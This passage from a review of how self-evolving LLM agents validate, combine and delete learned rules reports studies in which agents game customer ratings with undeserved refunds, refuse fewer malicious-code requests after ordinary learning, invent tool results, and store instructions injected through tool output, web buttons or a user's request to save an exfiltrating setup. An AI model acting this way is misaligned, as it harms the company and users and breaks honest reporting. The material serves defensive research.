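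The sixteen tests for an overly broad rule are mostly boundary cases. Some are close to the edge of the precondition, such as a customer whose mother came home from hospital yesterday. Others fall outside it but resemble cases that meet it, such as the emergency board meeting. The system also includes solved tasks that resemble the rule's original case. When limited to eight tests, choosing them this way exposed roughly twice as many bad rules as choosing at random.

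For each test x, the gate calculates Δ(x), the score with the rule minus the score without it. It combines these into three measures.

| Measure | How the gate calculates it | Required to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer gain | Average Δ where the rule should help | At least 3% |
| Boundary failure rate | Share of tests for an overly broad rule in which the score drops or the expected effect is missing | At most 5% |
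| Regression damage | Average drop on solved tasks, counting any improvement as zero | At most 1% |

If each test is a single run that either passes or fails, one failure in 16 is a 6.25% failure rate, which exceeds both the 1% and 5% limits. The rule therefore needs at least one net fix among the eight transfer tests and can't fail any of the other 32. Whether so few tests can support these limits is a separate question.

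Because the third measure counts improvements as zero, a repaired case can't hide a broken one, as it can in GRASP's totals.

Taken literally, the formula for the second measure would count a correct decision as a failure in the board-meeting case. The agent should charge $150, so the expected effect of a $0 fee will be missing. To avoid this, the airline would have to write the effect as a condition, with a fee of $0 if a close relative has died or is in hospital and $150 otherwise.

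### Narrowing a rule instead of rejecting it

FGSE accepts a rule that meets all three limits. If a rule helps enough but does too much harm, FGSE checks whether a narrower precondition would separate the tests the rule improved from those it broke. If so, it narrows the rule once, builds new tests and runs the gate again. It rejects any rule that fails this second run or can't be narrowed cleanly.

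In one example from Tang and colleagues, an agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule produced a transfer gain of 10.4%, but the agent also applied it when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. It failed three of its 16 boundary tests and caused regression damage of 2.7%. The system then narrowed the rule to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The new version passed all 16 tests, and regression damage fell to 0.8%.

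Narrowing also reduced the transfer gain to 7.6%. The airline would face the same trade-off if it replaced "emergency" with a close relative's death or hospital stay. The rule would no longer apply to the board meeting, but it might miss a customer who writes only "family emergency".

Some rules have no narrower version worth keeping. In another example, the agent learned to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. The rule sped up several tasks but failed 5 of 16 boundary tests, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. No simple condition separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones, so the gate rejected the rule.

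An agent can also discover during its work that a rule is too broad. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent in a small grid world learned the rule that it could open a door while holding the blue key. The rule ignored whether the door was locked. The agent met contrary evidence in the same episode and retired the rule within three decisions. In the next episode, it confirmed a replacement that accounted for the lock and the positions of other keys.

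GRASP also has a narrowing step, but applies it only to a winning edit that has passed the gate and still fails some cases that used to succeed. The airline's broad rule, with its nine fixes and two regressions, would not be narrowed, although it needs narrowing more than the rule that passed.

Another weakness of GRASP's procedure is that it shows the model the test cases that went wrong, asks for a narrower rule and then reruns the same 36 cases. They are no longer held-out cases, because the model has seen the failures and could write an exception that fits only those customers. FGSE builds new tests after narrowing. Tang and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee for a stricter version of their gate, but the guarantee holds only if the final tests played no part in writing or narrowing the rule.

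### What FGSE's results show

In one run, FGSE accepted 104 of 380 proposed rules. On average, these had a transfer gain of 10.8%, a boundary failure rate of 1.3% and regression damage of 0.6%. FGSE rejected another 101 rules that were useful enough to pass the first limit but had an average boundary failure rate of 22.8% and regression damage of 4.9%. A gate that measured only usefulness would have accepted these too, almost doubling the number of active rules.

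The 1.3% average is odd. If every accepted rule had faced 16 tests under a 5% limit, a single failure would have put it over the limit at 6.25%, so the average would be zero. Some of these rules must have had more tests or a looser limit.

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method. They count an accepted rule as harmful if it causes a regression on held-out tasks.

| Version of FGSE | Boundary failure rate | Regression damage | Accepted rules that were harmful |
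|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| No boundary tests | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| No tests on solved tasks | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 16.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| A language model's judgement instead of verifiers | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| No narrowing | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

Without boundary tests, boundary failures rose from 5.0% to 18.6%, which is unsurprising because the gate couldn't filter out rules that fail those tests. The share of harmful rules nearly tripled, from 3.6% to 10.6%, and this is better evidence because it was measured on other tasks. Free-form lessons were just as bad, even with a gate. They also have no stated precondition for the system to narrow.

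Narrowing helped mainly by preserving useful rules. Without it, the share of harmful rules rose only slightly, but the average transfer gain fell from 12.9% to 10.6%.

These differences are much less visible in the agent's overall success rate. Without boundary tests, task completion fell from 78.8% to 75.8% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, and success fell from 39.8% to 37.4% on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark. A team that watched only its overall rate might attribute a drop of two or three points to chance and miss the harmful rules accumulating in its library.

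The comparisons between FGSE and other methods are weaker. The main results table compares FGSE running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so part of any difference may come from the model. For example, the GPT-4 agent's 14.4% on WebArena is very little evidence about FGSE's gate.

Some rows share a model. On DeepSeek-V3.1, a method called ACE, which keeps revising a playbook from feedback, completed 68.2% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 78.8% for FGSE. 7.9% of ACE's updates were harmful, compared with 3.6% of FGSE's. On GPT-4o, the margin on WebArena was small, with 36.7% for the best method that reuses past experience and 39.2% for FGSE. These methods also differ from FGSE in how they write and retrieve rules. The tables include no version of FGSE that accepts every proposal, so unlike the GRASP experiments, they can't show how much the whole gate adds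 to task success.

### Choosing between the two

| | GRASP | FGSE |
|---|---|---|
| When the gate runs | After 48 tasks | After every task |
| Test cases | 36 earlier tasks, the same for every proposed edit | 40 cases chosen for each rule |
| Boundary cases | Only if the agent has already met some | Built for each rule |
| Limit on regressions | No more failures than the current library | Average drop of at most 1% |
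| Narrowing | For an edit that already passes, using the same tests | For a useful rule that fails, using new tests |
| Test runs per finished task | About 3.5 | Up to 240 |

FGSE needs far more test runs than GRASP. It proposes up to three rules after each task and runs 40 tests for each, with and without the rule, for up to 240 runs before any narrowing or repetition. GRASP waits for a full batch and tests all its proposals on the same cases, so it runs the baseline only once.

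GRASP provides better evidence that a gate improves an agent's work, because its experiments compare the same system with and without a gate. The tests in FGSE are better suited to a rule like the airline's, where the likely mistake is granting a waiver to someone who merely used the word "emergency".

A team could run GRASP's shared tests on every proposal and boundary tests only on the edits that pass. GRASP accepts an edit in about 64% of batches, so sixteen boundary tests, each run with and without the edit, would add an average of about 20 runs per batch to the existing 168, or about an eighth more computation. Neither paper tests this combination, but it would cover the main gap in GRASP's testing.

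Both gates test a new rule alongside the active rules. A system that accepts several edits in one round needs a further check, because two rules that are harmless separately may conflict. *SkillCycle* (2026) tests each edit in turn and then runs a second gate on the whole library.

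## What happens as rules accumulate, and can deletion undo the damage?

Suppose the airline's agent normally settles the change fee before moving a booking, then learns two rules in the same week. Under the first, it moves the booking before dealing with the fee, because seats sell out while customers explain their situation. Under the second, it ends the conversation as soon as the new booking appears, because customers dislike extra messages.

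| Rules in the context | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Settles the fee, moves the booking, ends the conversation | Correct fee |
| "Booking first" | Moves the booking, settles the fee, ends the conversation | Correct fee |
| "End when the booking appears" | Settles the fee, moves the booking, ends the conversation | Correct fee |
| Both | Moves the booking, ends the conversation | Nobody pays the fee |

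Each rule passes a test on its own, so a gate can catch this conflict only by testing the two together.

Shang and colleagues at Tencent examined such conflicts in an August 2026 study. They also report that an agent doesn't keep improving as its library grows, and that deleting bad rules doesn't repair the damage. They conclude that rules must pass a gate before they take effect.

### Harm from one rule, from two, and from a whole library

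Shang and colleagues measure success on held-out tasks. R(M) is the success rate with the current library M, and R(M ∪ A) is the rate after adding a set of rules A. The gain from A is the difference:

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

They use this to define three kinds of harm, which they call contamination:

- **Individual:** one rule lowers the success rate by itself, so g({a}) < 0.
- **Combinatorial:** neither rule does harm alone, but the pair does, so g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, while g({a, b}) < 0.
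- **Systemic:** the success rate rises until the library reaches some number of rules, k\*, and falls as it grows further.

The airline's two rules are a combinatorial case. Whether a real library has a peak like k\* is a question for experiment.

### Five rounds with and without a gate

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 hard tasks that an agent carries out in a real command-line shell, and a program checks the result. The agent wrote its rules from transcripts of 50 tasks. The gate ran its tests on 14 others, and the remaining 25 were for a final evaluation. The agent ran on the Hy3 model and attempted each task three times per round.

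The agent solved 46% of the 50 tasks with three general rules written by hand. One version then added every rule it wrote, and another used Verifier-as-Gatekeeper (VaG), the gate from Shang and colleagues.

| Round | Rules, no gate | Tasks solved | Rules, with VaG | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
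| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The two versions were level in round 3. The ungated agent then lost most of its gains, while the gated one kept improving with about a fifth as many rules. The gap was largest on the 17 tasks labeled hard in the benchmark, where the gated agent finished at 59% and the ungated one at 35%.

The decline is less certain than the table suggests. The fall from 62% to 50% is a difference of six tasks out of 50. The 95% confidence bands are about 30 percentage points wide and overlap at the intermediate rounds, so Shang and colleagues rely on the shape of the curves. They argue that chance variation across 50 tasks could not produce that shape. But they report only one five-round sequence for each version. The agent's early rules affect everything it writes later, so another run could have peaked at a different point or not at all.

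It is unclear whether the agent performed best in round 2 or round 3. The published results for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the published totals. Either way, the agent got worse after its best round.

A bigger problem is that the rules came from the same 50 tasks shown in the table. Shang and colleagues call these scores an optimistic upper bound. On the 25 tasks kept for the final evaluation, the gated library raised Hy3's success rate from 32% to 44%, or from eight tasks to eleven. It also raised the success rates of four other models by 8 to 16 percentage points. Shang and colleagues give no result for the ungated library on these tasks, so this evaluation can't show whether the gate helped.

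Shang and colleagues tested both final libraries on a second benchmark, in which the agent translates 200 instructions into single shell commands. It solved 57.5% with the three original rules, 65.5% with the 179 ungated rules and 69.0% with the 37 gated ones. The ungated library still helped, and the gate's lead shrank from 22 points to 3.5. They explain that short tasks draw on few rules, so bad rules have less chance to interfere. The gate may also matter less on tasks the rules weren't learned from.

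### How VaG selects rules

VaG has two stages. The first tests each candidate on its own:

1. A program checks that the rule has a name, a trigger condition and a body in the required format.
2. The agent attempts the 14 held-out tasks with and without the rule. The rule passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
3. A language model reads the rule and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing rules and unsafe advice.

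A rule that makes no difference in the replay can pass, because Shang and colleagues expect some rules to help only when combined with others.

The second stage chooses a set from the rules that passed. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the rule that would most improve success on the held-out tasks alongside those already chosen. It stops when no remaining rule improves the result. Each estimate is an average of three replays. At the airline, if the held-out cases included a fee, this stage would add "booking first" or "end when the booking appears", but not both.

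This greedy method can miss the best set. If two rules help only as a pair, neither improves the result alone, so the method never tries them together. Testing every combination would avoid this, but 15 candidates have 32,768 possible subsets.

Shang and colleagues removed one check at a time and measured success after round 5.

| Version of VaG | Tasks solved | Active rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 72% | 37 |
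| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No model review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay on held-out tasks | 62% | 45 |

Replay made the largest difference, which fits GRASP's result that a gate helps because it acts on measured outcomes. The format check made a difference of two points, which is equivalent to one task.

Shang and colleagues' main evidence that individually harmless rules can conflict is the eight-point loss without joint selection, but that loss may have another explanation. The first stage tests each rule on only 14 tasks, so it probably lets through some rules that are harmful on their own, which the second stage could then remove. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to find specific pairs of rules that cause failures only when used together.

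The gate also reuses the same 14 tasks in every round, so it can come to favour rules that happen to suit them.

Shang and colleagues write that replay needs no calls to a language model, which is doubtful because replay runs the agent, and the agent calls a model at every step. They may mean that no model grades the result. If the agent writes 35 rules in a round, as the ungated version did, testing each once on 14 tasks takes 490 runs, compared with 150 runs for the tasks themselves. At roughly 0.8 million tokens per run, the tests would use about 390 million tokens per round. The gate could still save tokens over time, because in round 5 the gated agent used 0.94 million tokens per task and the ungated one used 1.19 million.

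### Conflicts that a success rate misses

Experiments that install known pairs of rules provide stronger evidence that harmless rules can conflict. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, tested 312 pairs of similar skills in Claude Code. Adding the second skill reduced use of the first by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points when the added skill was unrelated. Task completion didn't fall.

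In one case, a project's "checkpoint" skill required the agent to save a handoff note without changing the Git repository. After the researchers added a similar skill, the agent used that one instead and committed the work. It still produced the note, so both runs would pass a test of task completion. When the second skill replaced the first, the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of cases.

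VaG's joint selection would also miss this conflict, because it measures only task completion. The airline has the same problem if its verifier checks that the customer has a new booking but doesn't check the fee.

Two rules can also interfere without contradicting each other. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes a model with two skills for writing commit messages in its context. The model followed all six rules of one skill and ignored the other, even the rules that didn't conflict with any others. When the two skills were merged into one file, the model followed the rules of both. The airline could likewise write one rule that requires the agent to move the booking, settle the fee and then end the conversation.

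Several conflicts at once do more damage than any one of them. In *SkillFusion* (2026), a model solved 82.3% of programming problems with a single skill and 71.6% when another skill directly contradicted it. With contradictions, duplicate instructions and competing preferences together, it solved 63.1%.

### Does every growing library decline?

A large library can hurt an agent's performance even if its rules are good. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* started with sets of helpful skills and expanded them to 202 skills. The pass rate fell by 21 points, according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review. The main cause appears to be that the agent chose the wrong skills. The estimated effect of the longer context was 7 points, with an interval from −13 to 25, so it could be zero or quite large. The experiment covered only 38 task-model pairings, all chosen because the original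 skills had helped, so the 21-point drop is a poor guide to ordinary libraries.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that other agents loaded fewer skills or none as their libraries grew, even though the relevant skills were still there. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of this decline occurred as libraries grew from one skill to ten, with little further change up to 30.

An agent's performance can depend on whether it loads all its rules at once or retrieves a few for each task. *EconSkills* (2026) tested a web agent on 360 tasks with a library of 50 skills. The agent solved 28.1% with no skills, 28.3% when the system retrieved five for each task, and 11.4% with all 50 in its context. Shang and colleagues' ungated agent carried all 179 of its rules, so part of its decline may come from the amount of text rather than from bad rules. Retrieving a few rules per task might have prevented that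 part without any gate, but they didn't test this.

Performance doesn't always decline as a skill library grows. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), it rose with library size in every domain and levelled off near 200 skills. The system drew its skills from human-made material, and the agent looked them up through a wiki instead of reading them all.

Quality seems to explain much of the difference. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) reports that a small model answering questions by searching the web got 59.3% right with a fixed skill library. When the library grew, the model got 60.3% right if each new skill had to run without errors and pass a review by a stronger model, and 36.3% without these checks. Even with the checks, growth added only one percentage point. Bad skills could do more harm here than bad text would, because these skills are programs that can override the agent's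 next action, and the researchers also trained the model on the results.

Rules that are each correct can still make a poor library. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a library for spreadsheet tasks that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells. A later edit fixed one real failure but weakened an earlier, correct method for calculating bonuses.

There is no fixed number of rules at which an agent starts to get worse. GRASP avoids this decline by keeping its library small, but a large library can also work if its rules are sound and the agent sees only the relevant ones.

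### How a bad rule outlives its deletion

Shang and colleagues' agent writes new rules with its current library in context, so a faulty rule can shape later ones. For example, the airline's agent might follow its broad emergency rule while helping a stranded traveller, then write "for urgent trips, refund the fare difference too". If the airline deletes the emergency rule, the refund rule remains, and its wording doesn't show where it came from.

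Shang and colleagues report a case in which a faulty rule about Git conflicts from round 3 led to two more in round 4, about merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original rule, the other two stayed in the library, and the agent still failed four of the seven Git tasks in the final evaluation.

A test of how much deletion could repair started with the ungated library from round 5. It first removed eight harmful source rules, then their descendants. Removing the descendants requires information that most systems don't keep.

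| Library | Tasks solved | Recovered from the 12.3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated, round 3 (the peak) | 62.3% | |
| Ungated, round 5 | 50.0% | |
| Round 5 without the source rules | 51.7% | 1.7 points |
| Round 5 without the sources and their descendants | 56.7% | 6.7 points |

The remaining 5.6 points are what Shang and colleagues call irrecoverable. They conclude that contamination is "structurally irreversible".

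The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since 1.7 points is about one task in 50 and 5.6 points is about three. A more serious problem is that Shang and colleagues formally define a descendant as any rule the agent wrote while the source was in its context. The ungated agent carried its whole library, so a source from round 3 would have all 74 rules from the last two rounds as descendants, and a source from round 1 would have 144. Shang and colleagues don't report how many rules the full cleanup removed. If they followed this definition, they deleted many good rules along with the bad ones, and the missing points may reflect that loss rather than irreparable damage.

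### Restoring an earlier library

Restoring a saved copy of the library from before the damage should work better than deleting rules from the damaged one. With the round 3 library restored, the agent would have the same 105 rules and the same model as before, so it should again solve about 62% of the tasks, allowing for chance variation, compared with 56.7% after the most thorough deletion. Shang and colleagues' statement that "no post-hoc operation can restore the pre-degradation state" is therefore wrong for any system that keeps copies.

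Restoring an earlier copy has its own drawbacks. The agent loses all 74 later rules, including any good ones. If the airline's agent had learned in round 4 not to read card numbers aloud, it would start doing so again. The team also has to know which copy to restore, which means running an evaluation after every round. And the restored library may still contain the rule that caused the problem. The faulty Git rule dates from round 3, so the agent would have it again and could derive the same rules from it.

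A team could recover some of the later learning by restoring the old library and then putting the 74 newer rules through a gate as candidates. Shang and colleagues didn't try this.

The paper's better argument for a gate is that the gated agent reached 72%, ten points above the ungated agent's best round. Restoring a saved copy can only return an agent to a level it has already reached.

Careful deletion can also work without a gate before activation. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let an agent use new rules immediately on hard programming problems. The system retired a rule if, after at least 100 uses, the agent's failures with it outnumbered its successes by at least 10% of those uses. It also limited the library to 50 active rules. Over 100 rounds, success on 40 held-out problems rose from about 26% to 58%, which suggests that deletion can sometimes keep up with inherited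 faults.

The same experiment shows that rules can be deleted too soon. When Zhang and colleagues allowed a rule to be retired after 20 uses as long as its successes did not outnumber its failures, the library shrank to two rules and the agent did slightly worse than at the start. Each of their tasks needed just one model call, so a bad rule could not affect later steps. An airline that waited for 100 uses before retiring a rule would also have to accept wrong waivers in the meantime.

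A faulty rule may be worth correcting rather than deleting. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps numbered versions of each skill, with explicit conditions for when it applies and what the agent should do. If these conditions approve a run that failed, or reject one that succeeded, a model proposes a revision. The system accepts the revision only if its verdicts match the outcomes of stored runs at least as well as the previous version's did. New skills still take effect immediately, and the check doesn't rerun the agent with the revised text.

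### Recording which rules influenced which

Shang and colleagues consider full cleanup impractical because existing libraries don't record which rules were in the agent's context when it wrote a new one. Such a record is not hard to add. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) adds one to mem0, an open-source memory system, in about 140 lines of code. It counts everything in the model's context as a parent of whatever the model writes. The purpose is privacy. If a user asks an agent to forget a door code, the code should also disappear from every summary that contains it.

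This catches every possible influence, but it also marks a lot of text that was not influenced. If someone deletes a random share p of the original messages, a memory derived from f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)^f. For p = 1% and f = 100, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions and reread earlier summaries, and 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time.

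Ameur and colleagues also tried recording only the three items most similar to each new memory. This method lost far fewer memories, but with the session summaries it left traces of 13 of 71 secrets.

An agent that reads its whole library before writing each rule creates the same problem as the session summaries. Almost every later rule descends from almost every earlier one, so a full cleanup deletes nearly everything. The record will be much more useful if the airline shows the agent only the current transcript and a few related rules.

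The affected rules can be rebuilt after deletion. In the privacy experiment, the agent's score on questions about past conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the 1% deletion. It returned to 27.9 once the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining messages.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, turn this into a procedure. When a source proves wrong, the system withdraws everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from sound material, and returns an item to use only after it passes validation. The six existing memory systems they tested left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. With complete records, the new procedure left none. On one benchmark, however, it rebuilt and validated only 22% to 45% of the items it tried to save.

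The records have to be nearly complete. When the researchers dropped 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything that follows from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that systems often destroy these links when they condense old notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends saving the record before deleting anything, so that the cleanup doesn't erase the evidence it needs. For the airline, that means storing each rule with the transcript it came from and a list of the rules the agent had read, and keeping that entry after the rule is deleted.

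## Can learned rules weaken an agent's safety?

The airline's agent should refuse some requests, such as a stranger asking for another passenger's itinerary. Learned rules can make it refuse such requests less often, even if none of the rules mentions privacy. They can also lead it to do whatever earns good ratings, including things the airline doesn't want.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

An agent that learns from feedback stores the actions that scored well and repeats them when it gets similar requests. This causes harm when the score measures something other than what the company wants, as when an undeserved fee waiver earns five stars. *TAME* (2026), a study of agent memory, warns that if a system keeps strategies only because they succeeded at tasks, its memory can fill up with shortcuts that score well but can't be trusted.

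In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated this in customer service. The language model Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the agent for 100 rounds. The simulated customer rated each reply, and the system saved the rating in the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests.

The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then started using refunds to get high ratings. The exact round is probably unimportant, since other customers could have prompted that first refund earlier or later. But a team that tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

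Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful, and then a new request. None of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response without these memories, but with them, the models gave one in 71.8% of cases on average. Unsafe responses here include those that needlessly cost the company money. In one case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund.

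These cases can't show how often real work produces misleading memories, because the researchers chose the memories themselves. Their prompt for the service agent also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. One of their simulated customers gave high scores only to salespeople who lied about a product.

### Newer models and the same shortcuts

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 cases of this kind on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with memory.

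| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok-4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 |
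| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 |

One case is worth about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. In sales, ten of the models already gave many unsafe responses without memory, so memory can't explain all of them. The customer service results are much clearer. With memory, ten models went from almost no unsafe responses to at least 90%.

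Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes make a model's safety training more likely to override its memory. In one of their medical cases, the memories showed that patients gave low ratings when they were sent to the emergency room. A user then reported a gunshot wound to the chest. Claude Sonnet 4 still told the user to call emergency services, while Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. A change fee is low-stakes, so the airline's agent would be more likely to follow its memory.

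A simple remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide for itself. This lowered the average rate of unsafe responses in the first study from 71.8% to 51.4%. Among the newer models, a similar reminder reduced GPT-5.2's rate in sales from 100% to 0% but left it at 100% in customer service. Kimi-K2's rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%. A team would therefore have to test the reminder on its own model, like any other prompt change.

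### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

An agent can also become less safe by learning from harmless work. Shao and colleagues put SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, through three rounds of learning on 50 real software problems, during which it distilled strategies from its earlier attempts. They then added these strategies to the model's context and tested it on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious code.

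| | Before learning | With learned strategies | With strategies and the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems solved | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Malicious requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The two rates for malicious requests don't add up to 100% because some responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

The learned strategies may not be responsible for the whole drop in refusals, because the prompt changed too. Before learning, it only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also encouraged the model to use past successes on the current task, which could weaken refusals by itself. The researchers could have checked this by testing the new wording with an empty memory. They did find a similar decline in Qwen2.5-72B with a different memory system. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to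 11.9%, and the share of malicious requests it fulfilled rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

Memory may also make an agent less honest about its failures. Shao and colleagues gave each of two models 30 tasks that required a broken tool. Each model invented a result in three more tasks (10 percentage points) with about 1,300 stored plans from earlier research tasks than without them. This is weak evidence because the difference is so small.

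A study with a better control supports the main finding. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let seven models learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks on each of three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the rate rose from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Claude's perfect record in the 40 cases doesn't mean that memory never makes it less safe.

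To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with an equal amount of extra system instructions. This experiment used a different memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 48% of the BrowserART tasks before learning, 64% with its memories and 49% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter more than their length. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that unsafe responses dropped substantially when researchers removed the agent's memory.

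Zhao and colleagues think this happens because memories of finished tasks teach an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Most of the newly unsafe cases they read involved either ordinary procedures or steps that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something in a house. In the household benchmark, however, the main effect of the memories in 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, was to correct output formatting that had previously stopped the agent from finishing. In those cases, the agent may have become more competent rather than more willing to do harm.

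### Experience can also make agents more cautious

Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against all four. The success rate fell from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B, but for two other models the attacks succeeded on only one fewer page.

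The agents probably learned caution from reading Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. An agent that learns from finished bookings has no such discussions to learn from.

The airline could store examples of refusals, but this can make an agent refuse too much. Zhao and colleagues added harmful tasks to an agent's experience and varied which of its responses they kept. Stored refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

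### How untrusted text becomes a standing rule

A malicious outsider may be able to add a rule without access to the rule library. An agent reads web pages, emails and attachments while it works, and their text becomes part of the transcript. The model that writes lessons from the transcript may then mistake a sentence in an attachment for company policy or a user's preference. The system saves the lesson outside the conversation, so it is still there in the next one, when the attachment is gone and the lesson looks like any other.

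Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often this happens. They added an instruction to the result of one tool call in an agent's first session and then let it continue with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems. With plain, unoptimised text, the results were:

| What happened | Share of runs, depending on the memory system |
|---|---|
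| The agent followed the instruction in the same session | 21% to 25% |
| The memory system stored at least part of it | 61% to 99% |
| The agent followed it in at least one later session | 15% to 46% |

The memory systems stored the instruction far more often than the agent immediately followed it. A team that only checks how its agent responds to a suspicious document could therefore miss a rule that the document added to the agent's memory.

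A stored instruction doesn't always reach the agent's context. In one banking run, a memory system stored the text word for word but didn't retrieve it later. Existing memories also compete with the new text. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one system it never did. But with another system, the agent still followed it at least once in 45% of runs.

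Companies already try to influence assistants in this way. In a February blog post, Microsoft (2026) described how some websites hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions ask the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. This figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

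A user can also plant a harmful rule through an ordinary request. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user has a coding agent set up a project so that it sends private settings to an outside address, then asks the agent to save this as the standard setup. When someone later asks for the standard setup, the agent leaks that person's settings too.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent alternated between malicious and related harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session with only its skill library carried over. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of those final tasks, compared with 1.5% when their earlier tasks had all been harmless.

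The low figure of 1.5% is compatible with the finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because Mao and colleagues ended their tests with harmless requests, while Zhao and colleagues ended theirs with harmful ones. Ordinary experience seems to make an agent more likely to agree to a harmful request, whereas a planted rule can make it do harm without being asked.

### Rerunning safety cases for every kind of rule

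A gate that measures only task success could approve many of these rules. SE-Agent's strategies raised its success rate by 14 points while its refusal rate fell by 45 points. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, learning made agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Agents in MemoryDojo did their ordinary tasks about as well after reading the planted instruction as before.

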